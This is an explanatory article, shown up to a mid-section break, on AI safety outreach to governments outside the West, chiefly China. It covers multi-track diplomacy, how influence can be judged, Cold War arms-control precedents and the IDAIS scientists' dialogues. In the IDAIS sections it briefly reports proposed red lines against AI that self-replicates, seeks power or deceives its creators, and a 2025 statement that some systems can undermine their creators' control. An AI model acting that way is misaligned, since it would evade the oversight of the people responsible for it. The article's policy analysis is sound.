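# Engaging governments outside the Western world on AI safety: outreach, diplomacy and the limits of influence

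## What outreach to governments is, and how its influence can be judged

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Since about 2018, researchers and organisations in the field have tried to win over governments outside the Western world, mainly in China but also elsewhere in Asia, in Africa and in Latin America. Japan and South Korea, both US allies, count here as outside the West. The main concern is the catastrophic risks that might come with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These risks are help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions.

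People who do this outreach cannot order a ministry to do anything. They meet officials, or people who know officials, and hope their ideas spread. It is hard to find out whether they do, partly because the meetings are private and partly because many of the people who describe them took part.

### Who approaches whom

Scientists give outreach credibility. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), for example, Chinese and Western scientists meet and issue joint statements. Non-profit organisations arrange many of the meetings. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought experts together since 2019 to discuss AI in national security, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Other groups, such as Concordia AI in Beijing, work from inside the country concerned.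 Philanthropists and some governments pay for such work. Outsiders also try to influence AI safety institutes (AISIs), the government-backed bodies that test advanced AI, research its risks or represent a country on AI safety, and these institutes in turn approach their counterparts abroad. China launched its equivalent, CnAISDA, in February 2025.

Governments rarely have a single office for outreach to persuade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American agencies or pairs of agencies with a stake in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models, let alone for diplomacy about their risks. Its list for China includes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the main AI regulator), the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs and state security, and the army. A foreign scientist can impress the foreign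 ministry without reaching the people who draft the CAC's rules. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes Chinese AI policymaking as highly contested, with many actors involved, so it is often a mistake to look for a single Chinese view.

### Tracks and channels

Diplomats sort talks into tracks. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks mix private experts with officials attending in an unofficial capacity, and Track 2 talks involve only private experts. The terms are about 40 years old, according to *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. In May 2024 American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their first official dialogue on AI, a Track 1 meeting. At almost the same time, experts from the two countries held a longer-planned and more detailed Track 2 exchange in Thailand,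 as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported. A Track 1.5 meeting took place in Beijing in August 2026, when Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

*A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), gives practical reasons for holding talks that bind nobody. Officials in Track 1.5 talks can test an idea without a public record, and the channel stays open if Track 1 breaks down. Experts in Track 2 talks can often speak more freely still, and the same people can go on meeting for years. To have influence, ideas from these talks need to reach policymakers or the public, so USIP stresses "transfer" mechanisms, such as confidential briefings and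 memos to officials, or speeches and articles for the public. Global Brief notes that transfer sometimes happens when a participant moves from the unofficial talks into official diplomacy. Influence also depends on who takes part. China-US Focus observes that most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or people from industry. They can brief a defence ministry well, but are probably less useful to a regulator who wants to know how to test a model.

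Dialogues are only one channel for outreach. Local organisations know the language and which office drafts what, and they look less like a foreign lobby. Training programmes teach the subject to students and officials, in the hope that some will later hold influential posts. A summit sets a public deadline, so civil servants have to write a position for their leaders to announce. An advisory panel gives experts a formal role and lets them write a report that governments have agreed to receive.

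Political scientists have two concepts for the people who use these channels. A policy entrepreneur is someone who invests time and standing in getting a government to adopt an idea. An epistemic community is a network of experts whom governments consult and who share knowledge and beliefs about what causes what. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay in a special journal issue on epistemic communities, uses a stricter definition. Members need not be natural scientists, but they must share values, standards for judging evidence and a policy project as well as these causal beliefs.

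In Haas's account, officials turn to specialists to interpret a technical problem when they do not know where their country's interest lies. If the specialists gain posts in ministries or international secretariats, their views can remain influential after the initial consultation. Political power still limits this influence. One study that Haas introduces, of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas outside political dispute. The account is also harder to apply to AI safety, because in it officials seek advice, while much outreach is started by experts who already have an answer and are looking for officials who need it. It therefore helps to check who initiated contact in each case.

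### A scale of results

Outreach can lead to very different things, and a record looks stronger than it is if they all go into one pile. From weakest to strongest:

1. Access: officials agree to meet, listen or reply.
2. Official wording: the idea turns up in a speech, a plan or a declaration.
3. New institutions: the government sets up a body with a mandate to work on the problem.
4. Binding rules or research money: companies must comply with something, or researchers receive funds for something.
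5. Changed conduct: a company or an agency acts differently, for example by running a test, delaying a release or switching a system off.

One step does not automatically lead to the next. China's State Council (its cabinet) included submitting a draft AI law in its legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024, but Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that the law then became a lower priority than more pressing economic problems, so there was wording but no rule. They also distinguish China's AI regulations, some of which provide for fines, from the non-binding guidelines of TC260, the standards committee under the CAC. A detailed guideline can contain more about safety than a short regulation and still rank below it here, because companies may ignore the guideline.

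The scale does not include meetings held or statements signed. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West. That count shows only that people organised and attended the dialogues. A joint statement shows that its signatories agree, which they may well have done before they met, but not whether any minister read it. Bennett's *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* makes the same point about scholarship schemes, where it is easy to count the scholarships and graduates but much harder to know what the students would have done without the money.

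Outreach activity can increase while its influence declines. The contest essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) argues that policy cooperation between the two countries broke down under the second Trump administration while cooperation on AI governance research intensified. If that is right, anyone who measured progress by counting workshops in those months would have missed the breakdown in policy cooperation.

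The difficulty of judging influence predates AI outreach. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* attributes it to dialogues that differ too much for a standard test and to backers who want to measure different things. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a guide for donors, says that people who talk about "building trust" seldom explain how trust turns into policy. Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy*, a RAND study of security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, asks separately how the talks changed the participants and whether the ideas influenced official policy.

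### Four rival explanations

When a government adopts a rule that outsiders urged on it, the outsiders may have had no influence on the decision. Each case therefore has to be tested against four other explanations. Bennett warns against the common mistake of investigating the favoured explanation in depth and the others only briefly.

Domestic politics is the first alternative explanation to consider because it is always present. Qiao-Franco and van Beek write that regulating AI's harms has been high on Chinese officials' agenda since 2017, and that in 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". If a visiting scientist urges officials to make AI controllable years later and then finds the word in a new plan, it may have come from the Politburo rather than the scientist.

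Governments also copy foreign laws and standards, which they can do by reading them online. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The comparison was meant to identify subjects worth discussing, and it does not show how the overlap arose. Chinese drafters could have read the American risk framework, or both sides could have faced the same problem and independently described it in similar terms.

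Governments, including those of smaller countries, may also engage on AI safety to gain prestige or a say in international decisions. Qiao-Franco and van Beek see in China's AI diplomacy both an ambition to shape global rules and a fear of isolation from the world's technology and markets. A government with those motives has reason to sign a declaration or found an institute whether or not anyone has convinced it that AI could escape human control.

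Incidents can also prompt new rules. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, China tends to introduce AI rules when a practical need arises. It issued rules on deepfakes in 2022 and interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. That release was a big enough shock that it might have led to some sort of rule even without outreach.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and outreach can also have played a part. An incident creates the kind of uncertainty in which, according to Haas, officials start to ask experts for advice. Judging the influence of outreach therefore means asking whether the government would have adopted much the same rule at about the same time without it.

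### Process tracing, with a small calculation

Process tracing is a method for answering that sort of question about a single case. The investigator lists the steps that must have happened if an explanation is true, and checks each against documents and testimony. Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, recall an image of fifty dominoes lying flat on a table, where either the first knocked down the rest or someone bumped the table. An investigator couldn't tell which happened from the first and last dominoes alone, but might be able to from the way the ones in between fell, or from a witness who heard them go down one after another.

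Outreach might shape a rule through steps like these: an expert raises an idea at a meeting, a participant passes it to an official, the official helps write a draft, and the draft becomes the rule. If the relevant clause was already in a government draft before the first meeting, the meeting did not put it there. Bennett calls this a hoop test, which an explanation must pass but gains little by passing. A dated memo that recommends the clause and cites the meeting would be "smoking gun" evidence. It would strongly support the explanation, but its absence would prove little, especially where files are closed.

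Most evidence is weaker than either, and here some arithmetic helps. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a simple form for odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if outreach caused the rule than if it did not. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

In this example, the odds that outreach caused a new rule start at 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. This is slightly generous to outreach, since giving it the same weight as each of the four rival explanations would make the odds 1 to 4. If the rule shares a phrase with an earlier statement by experts, that might be 1.5 times as likely if outreach mattered as if it didn't. Multiplying the starting odds by 1.5 gives 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. If the evidence is instead an insider's account of how the clause got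 into the draft, that might be 6 times as likely if outreach mattered. Multiplying the same starting odds by 6 gives 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

Multiplying again to combine both pieces of evidence gives odds of 3 to 1, but this is valid only if the insider's account would be equally strong evidence once the phrase is known. Often it would not be, because an insider who has seen the phrase in print may build the story around it. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) requires this check. It also calls for comparing outreach with each concrete rival explanation separately, whereas the calculation above lumps all four together. A shared phrase might be quite surprising if domestic politics alone produced the rule, but it would be expected if the drafters copied a foreign law containing it, so finding the phrase could properly *lower* the odds on outreach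 relative to that explanation.

Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive at a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. The insider's ratio of 6 is far below that, and would move someone who began at odds of 1 to 9 only to 2 to 3. Fairfield and Charman concede that such numbers are largely arbitrary. The exercise is useful mainly for showing whether two people disagree about the starting odds or about how much weight to give a particular document.

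### Interested witnesses

The 6 in the example also depends on who the insider is. Bennett notes that programme managers generally want to show that their programme is succeeding. People who organise dialogues have funders to satisfy and years of work to justify, and most of them sincerely believe that the work matters. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits Track 2 dialogues with an important role in shaping policy discussions, but Brookings runs one of these dialogues and would probably have made the claim whether or not it was true.

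Fairfield and Charman deal with this by treating the evidence as a person's statement that the meeting changed the policy, never as the fact that it did. They then ask how likely the person would be to say so if the meeting had changed the policy and if it had not. An organiser might have a 90 per cent probability of crediting the meeting if it had mattered and 60 per cent if it had not. The ratio is then 1.5, no better than for the shared phrase. To raise it to 6, the second figure would have to fall to 15 per cent, which would require a witness with little to gain from the story.

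The claim in Tech Policy Press that the Brookings-Tsinghua talks "helped lay the groundwork" for the official Geneva meeting of 2024 needs to be checked in the same way. Agenda papers from before the meeting would help, as would testimony from an official who took no part in the unofficial talks. Officials' interests are usually the opposite of organisers', since a ministry seldom gains by admitting that foreigners suggested its policy. Their silence or denial is therefore weak evidence that the talks had no influence, and an official who credits outsiders deserves more weight than an organiser who claims the credit.

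## The Cold War precedent: scientists and nuclear arms control

During the Cold War, private experts tried to influence a rival government on nuclear weapons, and historians have had decades to look for evidence that it worked. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death, calling for dialogue between East and West. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. The Pugwash conferences that grew out of this meeting invited people as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Pugwash and its longtime president, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

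A prize is poor evidence of influence on governments. In *Article Review Forum No. 852*, Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) discuss a set of new histories of Pugwash. Clavarino writes that Pugwash's effect on nuclear policy is probably the hardest thing about it to assess. She also notes that Rotblat himself wrote many of the earlier works on Pugwash.

### The argument against missile defence

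The best-known claim for Pugwash's influence concerns anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. American strategists came to think these defences dangerous because they could encourage a first strike and an arms race. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack could destroy 900 of the other side's. The victim could still fire 100 back, enough to ruin the attacker's cities, so neither side attacks. If one side then builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles, it is nearly useless against a salvo of 1,000, but it might stop all of the surviving 100, and striking first begins to look survivable. The other side sees this and builds more missiles. If both sides give up their defences, each keeps its power to retaliate and has less reason to build more missiles.

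Soviet scientists did not at first accept that ABM systems should be limited or banned so that each side could still retaliate. According to Evangelista, the Americans at Pugwash worked hard to persuade them. The biochemist Paul Doty and a group around him at Harvard continued the discussion with Soviet scientists in an offshoot of Pugwash. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Five years later the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

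In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) attributes the change to an epistemic community, a concept Haas set out in the same journal issue. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to guide them and relied on experts' theories and models. In Adler's account, a group of American experts worked out the theory, their government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. The article appeared within weeks of the Soviet collapse, too early to use the Moscow archives that opened afterwards. It focuses mainly on the American side, so it explains where the idea came from better than why Soviet leaders adopted it.

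The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He interviewed Russian and Western activists and policymakers and worked in the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He concluded that foreign scientists and activists "at times" played a crucial role, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones.

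Evangelista found a September 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, particularly valuable. Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the treaty was signed to justify continued state support, so he had good reason to make the group look useful. The organisers of today's dialogues have a similar incentive. The archives did not settle the matter either. Spencer's notes of a conversation with Evangelista, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, record that the archives held less than one might hope.

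The scientists' explanation meets one necessary condition, since American scientists were making the argument against missile defence to Soviet colleagues well before the Soviet government accepted it. But McNamara had made the same argument, so its adoption in Soviet policy does little to show whether it came through the scientists or through him. Soviet leaders also had a military reason to want a treaty, whether or not they accepted the argument, because it would stop the missile defence that the United States was building, probably with better technology than theirs.

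*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes the ABM Treaty as having served disarmament, stability and national advantage all at once, so people with quite different aims could support it. The Soviet signature therefore does not show that Soviet leaders had come to believe the stability argument. Later events give some reason to doubt that either government had fully accepted it. The historian James Cameron recounts that Thomas Schelling, one of the main thinkers behind the argument, thought the 1972 agreements fitted it well but complained in 1985 that arms control had since "gone off the tracks".

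The scientists probably made the American proposal easier for Soviet experts to understand, and perhaps quicker to negotiate. It is much less clear that there would have been no treaty without them.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Scientists who wanted to end nuclear testing had to answer opponents' argument that the Soviet Union could cheat on a ban by testing underground. Underground explosions send out seismic waves, as earthquakes do, and instruments close to a test site can pick up weaker signals than instruments abroad. But the Soviet government had never let foreigners install instruments near its test sites.

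On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban. The stations were also meant to improve estimates of the size of tests under the existing 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet approval was "unprecedented", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists to Monitor Near Soviet A-Site* (1986), which reported that the Americans would be based at Karkaralinsk, near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan.

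Americans and Soviets set up the three Soviet stations that July and August and ran them together. In September 1987 fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region to find out how sensitive the stations were and how well high-frequency seismic waves travelled.

This counts as changed conduct on the scale of results, because the Soviet government let foreign scientists work beside one of its most secret sites. The NRDC's proposal was specific enough for the leadership to approve in one decision, and it had an influential supporter in Yevgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* (1986) quoted Velikhov and the American team's leader, Thomas Cochran, speaking at a news conference after a meeting that included the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

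The project is harder to credit with the Soviet halt to testing, because Gorbachev had announced a moratorium in the summer of 1985, nearly a year before the agreement. In its instructions for the joint work, the party put Velikhov in charge and told the propaganda department to publicise the work with an interview in *Pravda* and a television story from one of the project's stations. The leadership evidently saw the project as a way to advertise a policy it already had.

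The American government, which most needed convincing, went on testing until 1992. Writing in *Science & Global Security*, Van der Vink and Paine describe how opponents of a ban exaggerated the uncertainties of monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw. If they are right, better seismometers could answer the stated objection without changing the opponents' minds. Still, American specialists later counted the project's stations inside the Soviet Union among the most important improvements in their country's ability to measure Soviet tests.

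### China's arms control specialists

China's early use of Pugwash is a warning to organisers of dialogues. *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (Barrett, 2018) shows from newly available Chinese archives that senior party officials helped choose the scientists who attended between 1957 and 1964, shaped their message and set their objectives. Those objectives included winning over sympathetic foreign scientists and, in 1960, perhaps opening a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. China stopped attending in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test.

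The historian John Krige, in the same review forum, thinks Barrett is too hard on the Chinese, because other delegations also had national strategies and some American members kept in close touch with the White House. This seems fair, but it widens the problem, because it means several governments were using the meetings to influence the scientists.

China had few arms control specialists when it joined the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, in 1980. Foreign contact helped produce more. ISODARCO, a school that Italian members of Pugwash founded in 1966, ran many seminars in China, and from 1988 Chinese and foreign specialists met at a series of conferences under its name.

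In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) asks how taking part in such institutions might change a country's policy. Officials may copy a forum's routines to get by in it, be persuaded by its arguments, or go along because they care what others think of them. The growth of China's specialist community owes much to copying. A delegation in Geneva needs specialists at home to write its instructions, and those specialists have to learn the technical language of the negotiations.

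Johnston explains China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 mainly by its concern for its reputation. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would lock in China's disadvantage. Johnston finds no reward or threat big enough to explain why China accepted this. He argues that its leaders did not want to be seen blocking a treaty that most of the world supported. The specialists did not make the decision, but they had a part in this account because they knew what other countries expected and could tell their superiors how a refusal would look.

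Others explained the signature differently at the time. *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article in The Japan Times, recalled that some commentators credited international pressure and others Japan's partial suspension of aid. The writer himself guessed that China expected a technical breakthrough that would let it do without tests. China kept testing until the end of July 1996, which is consistent with wanting to finish its programme first, although a government worried about its reputation might have done the same.

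China has announced no test since, so its conduct apparently changed. Even if Johnston is right about the reason, prestige explains the result at least as well as outreach does. Specialists trained through foreign contact made it easier for China to act on its concern for prestige, but there is little sign that they created that concern.

Meanwhile, the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories had begun to work together directly. From 1994, scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia in the United States met counterparts from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. They worked on verification and on protecting nuclear material from theft, and in 1998 they jointly demonstrated protective equipment in Beijing. Few unofficial visitors could have had such access to the people who built the weapons.

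In May 1999 a US House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on American warheads. The Cox Report treated scientific exchange as one route for espionage, and the laboratory programme ended. Whatever trust the scientists had built did not protect the programme from a much wider political scandal.

The earlier contacts also did not settle how Chinese experts think about arms control. Researchers who followed a decade of Chinese assessments found that Chinese strategists generally view the subject in terms of power politics. Writing in War on the Rocks, the researchers saw little ground for optimism.

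### Did leaders only use the scientists?

Sceptics argue that in all of these cases leaders listened to scientists who told them what they already wanted to hear. The state chose most of the Soviet and Chinese delegates. Krige observes that Jerome Wiesner, a US presidential science adviser who attended Pugwash, needed no instructions because he would naturally present the views current in Washington. Many observers credited the end of the Cold War to Ronald Reagan's hard line and thought the activists' influence negligible.

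In a review of *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) calls the Reagan explanation part of a "conservative mythology". He has a stake in the question because he helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, one of the movements whose influence the book defends.

The sceptics' argument is strong for the 1985 moratorium and China's early attendance at Pugwash, but weaker where a leadership was divided. A leader who already leans towards restraint may still need a respectable technical argument to use against the generals. In that case, an expert who supplies one can change the decision without changing the leader's mind. Evangelista describes this kind of influence when he claims that outsiders encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones. To confirm his claim, historians would need records of a decision that was going the other way until somebody used the scientists'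 argument, and they have found few such records in the archives.

Influence is most plausible where local experts could reach top leaders. Evangelista told Spencer that before about 1989, Soviet civilians had difficulty reaching the leaders, but if they did and their ideas caught on, the state would carry them out. Afterwards Gorbachev lost control, other pressures grew, and civilians found it harder to have that kind of influence.

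Access to leaders was not enough if they were not ready to listen. Kosygin heard the case against missile defences directly from the American defence secretary and rejected it. It also helped to ask for something specific that a government could agree to, such as limiting interceptors or admitting three seismic stations. Japanese scientists at Pugwash wanted to abolish nuclear weapons altogether, but in the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as their starting point.

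### How far the comparison with AI goes

People concerned with AI have already drawn on this history. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends Adler's article as evidence that communities of experts can influence powerful institutions, and a commenter on the post had used the article to draw lessons for governing military AI. The closest parallel is that no government has lived through a catastrophic loss of control over AI, just as none had lived through a nuclear exchange, so officials who take the danger seriously have to rely on experts' reasoning. Foreign experts also still need local colleagues who can reach the right official.

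American arms controllers first persuaded their own government, which then offered the Soviet Union a treaty that would bind both sides. A researcher who urges safety rules on Beijing today usually has no such offer to make, and a Chinese official can reasonably ask whether Washington will accept the same rules. A mutual commitment would have to come from the current US-China talks on AI.

Private companies build and sell most frontier AI, whereas nuclear weapons belonged to states. A government that agrees to a limit on AI therefore has to impose it on firms that may lose money by complying. Many agencies also compete to shape Chinese AI policy, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe, so winning over one leader's adviser may achieve less than it did in Moscow before 1989.

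Verifying an AI agreement would probably be harder as well. A large underground explosion shakes the ground across borders, and scientists had studied such signals for decades before they went to Semipalatinsk. Training an AI model uses a lot of electricity and many specialised chips, but neither reveals much about what the model can do. Inspectors would need to look inside data centres or test the models, and both could expose commercial and military secrets. Joint work on testing could therefore attract the same suspicion of espionage that ended the laboratory exchanges.

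## Scientists' dialogues with China

In 2018 some effective altruists, who were among the people most worried about advanced AI, advised against outreach in China. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has supplied AI safety with much of its money and staff. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, argued in *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* that a first message is very hard to take back, because articles stay online for years and first impressions last. The risk was greater in China, where the government distrusts outside groups that promote grassroots change and a blacklisting is almost irreversible.

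Early Chinese translations had already gone wrong. The first term for "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and could be mistaken for a political ideology. One proposed translation of "existential risk" (a threat to humanity's survival) differed by one character from the name of a computer game.

In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Benjamin Todd, who then led 80,000 Hours, recommended first meeting a few people with key expertise in person, and writing for the public only after a local community of about 100 had formed and tested the material. He later thought he might have been too negative about smaller countries with cultures closer to the West, but he still wanted a capable native-language team in place first.

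This advice was about spreading a social movement and was based mainly on mistakes made in Britain and the United States. It probably still applies to AI safety, because a ministry that first hears of the subject from foreign campaigners may keep treating it as a foreign campaign. Brian Tse, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide with Todd, later founded Concordia AI in Beijing.

### AlphaGo and the fear of a race

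Another worry was that officials who heard how powerful AI might become would try to get it first. An often-cited example is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the world's top player, Ke Jie of China, in May 2017. That July, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many writers have called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 set off a surge of American research spending.

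Much of the evidence goes back to a single New York Times report, in which two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI said that Lee's defeat had made a profound impression on politicians. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* reprinted the claim, and Quartz and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, published versions citing the same two professors. CFR, another American think tank, later presented the Sputnik comparison as fact. This repetition adds no evidence to the professors' original testimony, but that testimony deserves some weight because they were close to the policy and had no obvious reason to credit a foreign company's program.

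Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo probably came too late to prompt the plan. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, points out that the plan appeared less than two months after the match. But the State Council dated it 8 July, six weeks after Ke Jie lost, which is very little time to draft a plan for almost every field and get a large bureaucracy to agree to it. If AlphaGo did influence the plan, the 2016 match is the more likely cause.

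Other good explanations of China's AI plan don't involve AlphaGo. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, never mention it and attribute the plan to China's tradition of central planning, a science ministry that was losing influence, and a wish to depend less on foreign technology. In the plan itself, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the State Council pointed to the AI strategies that leading developed countries were issuing. Wu, Lu and Zhu (2020), in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, write as experts who worked on the plan and date it 2015–2030. This may mean that preparations began before AlphaGo played Lee, or only that the drafters preferred round numbers.

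AlphaGo probably helped the plan's supporters get attention, and perhaps money, for something China would have done in some form anyway. It is also a poor test of what safety researchers do, because Chinese officials saw a foreign program win at a game that matters a great deal in China, without any warning that such programs might escape control. The plan itself did more to feed a race, on the American side. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to the plan's publication.

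### How the International Dialogues work

The IDAIS meetings are close to what Todd recommended, since they bring small groups of experts together in person. Four scientists convened the first meeting. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The others were Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua.

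The Safe AI Forum runs the IDAIS series with local partners such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to IDAIS, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, which removes one conflict of interest but doesn't tell us who funds it.

IDAIS does not explain on its website how it chooses participants or who writes the first draft of a statement. Most signatories are professors of computer science or scholars of governance. A few have worked in government, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In Beijing and Venice, the participants agreed on their statement after the first day's discussions and presented it to officials or policymakers on the second. The organisers probably brought a draft, because 25 people would struggle to write a detailed text in a day.

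### What the scientists asked for, and what governments did

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford, and its statement is dated 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The statement's main demands, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), were that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that government agencies fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. No government is known to have adopted either quota.

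The Oxford signatories also wanted governments to define "red lines". If a system crossed one, its developer would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their models would not cross these lines.

The government measures closest to what the statement called for predated it. China already required many providers of generative AI to file their algorithms and security assessments with the CAC. The day before the statement, President Biden had signed an order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration has since rescinded that order. Neither measure required developers to shut anything down. The declaration that China and the United States signed at Bletchley mentioned problems of control, but diplomats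 usually settle such texts well before a summit, so a statement issued on the eve is very unlikely to have shaped it.

The scientists set out the red lines in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. They wanted a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power or deceive its creators, and on AI that enables people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

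The Chinese standards committee TC260 used similar language when it told providers of generative AI to be cautious with models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". But Siddiqui and colleagues date that standard to February 2024, so the Beijing meeting cannot have been its source. The Oxford meeting could have been, though nothing links the two. TC260 also asked only for caution, not a ban, and its text is non-binding. A later draft dropped a reference to AI-made chemical or biological weapons. The US and China have both accepted only one red line, that AI should not control decisions on nuclear weapons, and it covers none of the abilities on the scientists' list.

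There is a stronger case that the Beijing statement influenced a company. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed it. Two months later Zhipu joined the safety pledges that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul, while China's government did not sign the governments' statement there. The meeting in Beijing may have prepared Zhang for the pledge, or he may have been willing to sign both because Zhipu wanted to be seen among the world's leading developers.

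The Venice meeting, in September 2024, produced proposals for institutions. Its signatories called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country gains from it whoever pays. They asked for:

- international agreements and authorities to prepare for AI emergencies;
- "safety assurance frameworks", under which developers would give fuller guarantees that their systems are safe;
- more money for safety research, and for ways to verify what developers and states claim about their systems.

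Governments have not set up a global authority to do the first of these jobs. The European Union requires safety evaluations of the most capable models, but it adopted that law before the scientists met in Venice. Several governments were already funding safety research through their AI safety institutes, so any later increase is hard to trace to the statement.

By the time the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they could cite experiments. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require developers to test models and monitor them after release, and they wanted an international body to coordinate standards for verifiable red lines. They also called for research on systems designed to be safe from the start.

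The day after that meeting ended, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international organisation for AI. The proposal is weak evidence that the meeting succeeded. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese government initiative of October 2023, issued before IDAIS's first statement, that already supported an international institution within the United Nations framework. An organisation for cooperation would also be much weaker than one that checks whether developers keep to red lines. IDAIS had listed no further meeting by July 2026.

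### Private talks with companies

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had held their own talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation known for its work in the Middle East, convened the meetings.

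These talks had an advantage over IDAIS, because company staff can change how their employer tests a model without waiting for a law. Secrecy also allows people to discuss weaknesses in their own systems. But the newspaper's report establishes little more than that the two sides had access to each other. No joint statement or commitment is publicly known, so outsiders cannot compare what the companies did later with anything they agreed to in Geneva.

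### How much the two countries agree

Dialogue makes more sense if the two sides already share some concerns. Two studies looked for common ground in public documents, and they give rather different impressions.

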